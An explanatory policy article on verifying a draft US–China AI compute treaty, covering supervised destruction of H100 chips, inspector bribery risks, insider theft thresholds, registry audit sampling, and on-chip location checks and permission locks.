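Governments and companies will object to letting foreign inspectors near their computers. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. Baker thinks the problem is manageable, since the United States and the Soviet Union once told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could also watch former missile factories from outside, where they weighed and sometimes x-rayed vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

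A host should find it easier to let inspectors watch chips being destroyed than to let them into a working data centre, because it can remove the storage drives and send the rest of the hardware to a separate site where nothing secret happens. Someone could divert the chips on the way, so the inspectors would need to seal the load at the data centre's gate.

Inspectors also need access to suspicious sites. The draft treaty would give a country 24 hours to admit them, but only after the treaty's executive council had agreed to the visit. The council would start with the United States and China as its only members and decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies, as the draft allows.

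A bribe could be very cheap compared with the value of the chips. Two hundred servers with eight H100s each contain 1,600 chips, worth $50 million at the 2025 price. Even if the chips had lost 80% of their value, a thief could offer an inspector $500,000 for a false signature and give up only 5% of the proceeds. A state that could not buy the chips legally might pay far more.

Frequent rotation would help here too, as would sending test results and weights directly to both governments. A bribed inspector would then have to fake the measurements as well as sign the form. The draft treaty already requires its technical body to share everything it receives with both governments.

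Staffing is a serious problem for export checks. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS is short of money and relies on outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, but they think this would not fully close the gap. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work. If the exporter chose and paid the auditor, however, the auditor would again answer to the company it was checking.

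Supervising destruction would take far fewer people than inspecting every data centre. If the world scrapped a million H100-class chips a year, in 125,000 servers, one inspector per server would need 31,250 hours a year at the 15 minutes a server estimated earlier. That is about 21 full-time jobs, or 42 if inspectors worked in pairs. Travel, waiting and holidays might double or triple the figure, but it would still be small for an international agency. This assumes that owners send their chips to a few sites in large batches. If thousands of data centres each scrapped a few chips a week, inspectors would spend most of their time travelling.

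### How much could one person take?

A lone thief could plausibly steal a server with eight H100s. The chips alone are worth about $250,000, so the theft would be a serious loss for the owner, but it would hardly threaten a treaty. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The table extends Scher and colleagues' estimate of how long different numbers of H100s would take to perform that many operations if the chips worked together efficiently.

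| H100s | What the number represents | Time to reach the banned level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One chip | 32 years |
| 8 | One server | 4 years |
| 16 | The most the draft allows without monitoring | 2 years |
| 758 | The US licensing threshold | 15 days |
| 1,600 | The batch of 200 servers | 7 days |

By the draft's estimate, smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A thief stealing one server a month would need more than 1,000 years to reach the lower figure.

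Nuclear inspectors accept a similar limit, since the IAEA designs its checks to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material. According to Baker, the known diversions from sites under its standard safeguards, in countries such as Yugoslavia and South Korea, reportedly involved tiny amounts. Belfield uses the same reasoning to suggest that random audits of a chip registry would probably be enough, because training the most advanced models takes so many chips.

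The sampling formula given earlier supports him on large diversions. In a registry of a million chips, an audit of about 4,000 would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 758. Auditors would have to check about 171,000 to have the same chance of detecting a loss of 16. The draft treaty's threshold is therefore much too low for random audits alone to enforce.

Repeated small thefts could cross that threshold. A study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that a US supercomputing centre physically replaced about 0.45% of its advanced Nvidia chips each year because of faults. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, and chance would typically move the total up or down by about 20. A technician who reported 20 working chips as faulty over a year and took them from the scrap would barely affect the statistics, but would have more chips than the draft allows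 outside monitoring. The simplest defence is to have someone else test every chip that a technician reports as faulty.

An organised ring of ten insiders, each stealing one eight-chip server a month from a different data centre, would take 80 chips a month and pass the US threshold of 758 in under ten months. If each site had 10,000 chips and auditors checked 300 of them after the first month, each audit would have about a 22% chance of finding a loss, and the chance that at least one of the ten would find a loss is 91%. A central registry could therefore expose a ring that no single site would notice, if every site reported its shortages. If the thieves had recorded the chips as destroyed, all ten audits would probably find nothing.

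A lone insider could divert more chips by signing false paperwork than by carrying them out. One false certificate for the batch of 200 servers would release 1,600 H100s, more than twice the US threshold and 100 times the draft treaty's. A lorry driver is also a greater risk than a technician with a bag, because a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, which exceeds the draft's threshold. Two-person rules are therefore most valuable for destruction, transport and changes to the registry, and less important for routine repairs.

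Small thefts could also become more serious over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, eight H100s could do in about 54 days what takes them four years today. The draft treaty would restrict AI research partly for this reason, since a threshold that is safe today could otherwise soon be too high.

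### Location checks and the destroyed chip

Chips can also help to report on themselves. In a delay-based location check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The server measures how long the reply takes. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from a chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. (Belfield gives the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China as a few microseconds, but over that distance it would be tens of milliseconds.)

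The check is attractive as a guard against insiders because it does not depend on anyone in the building. If somebody removes a chip, it stops replying, and the owner or BIS could find out that day. A replica with a copied label cannot sign the reply. The checks would also be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the network of servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Researchers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own.

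A determined state might still cheat by taking over one of the trusted servers, or by using very fast private connections to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. It could also extract a chip's secret key so that another device could reply in the chip's place. A lone thief probably couldn't do any of this. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that existing chips were probably not secure enough against the most capable states, and that better ones would take at least two years.

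The checks also work only when a chip is switched on and connected, so they cannot locate one in a lorry or a warehouse, where much of the equipment awaiting destruction spends its time. Once the registry lists a chip as destroyed, its failure to respond is no longer suspicious, because a shredded chip would not respond either. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and requiring their owners to deliver them to a US embassy or similar office within a day or two. This has the same problem, because nobody would request a chip that was listed as destroyed.

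The registry could keep a watch list of chips certified as destroyed. A reply from one of them would prove that its destruction certificate was false, but a thief could avoid detection by keeping the chip off outside networks.

Checking the chip just before destruction would be more useful. Staff could switch it on in front of inspectors from both sides, have it sign a fresh message, and then keep it in sight until it went into the shredder. This would tie the certificate to a particular chip instead of a label. Chips that were already broken would need a physical examination instead.

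One on-chip measure could still work after a false certificate of destruction. Belfield describes chips that need regular electronic permission to keep running and that slow down or stop without it. If the registry ended a chip's permission when it listed the chip as destroyed, a thief could use the chip only for parts. Chips already in use were not built this way, and the design would have to withstand tampering by whoever had the chip. The office that issued permissions would become an obvious target for bribery, so renewing one should require two people who answer to different parties.
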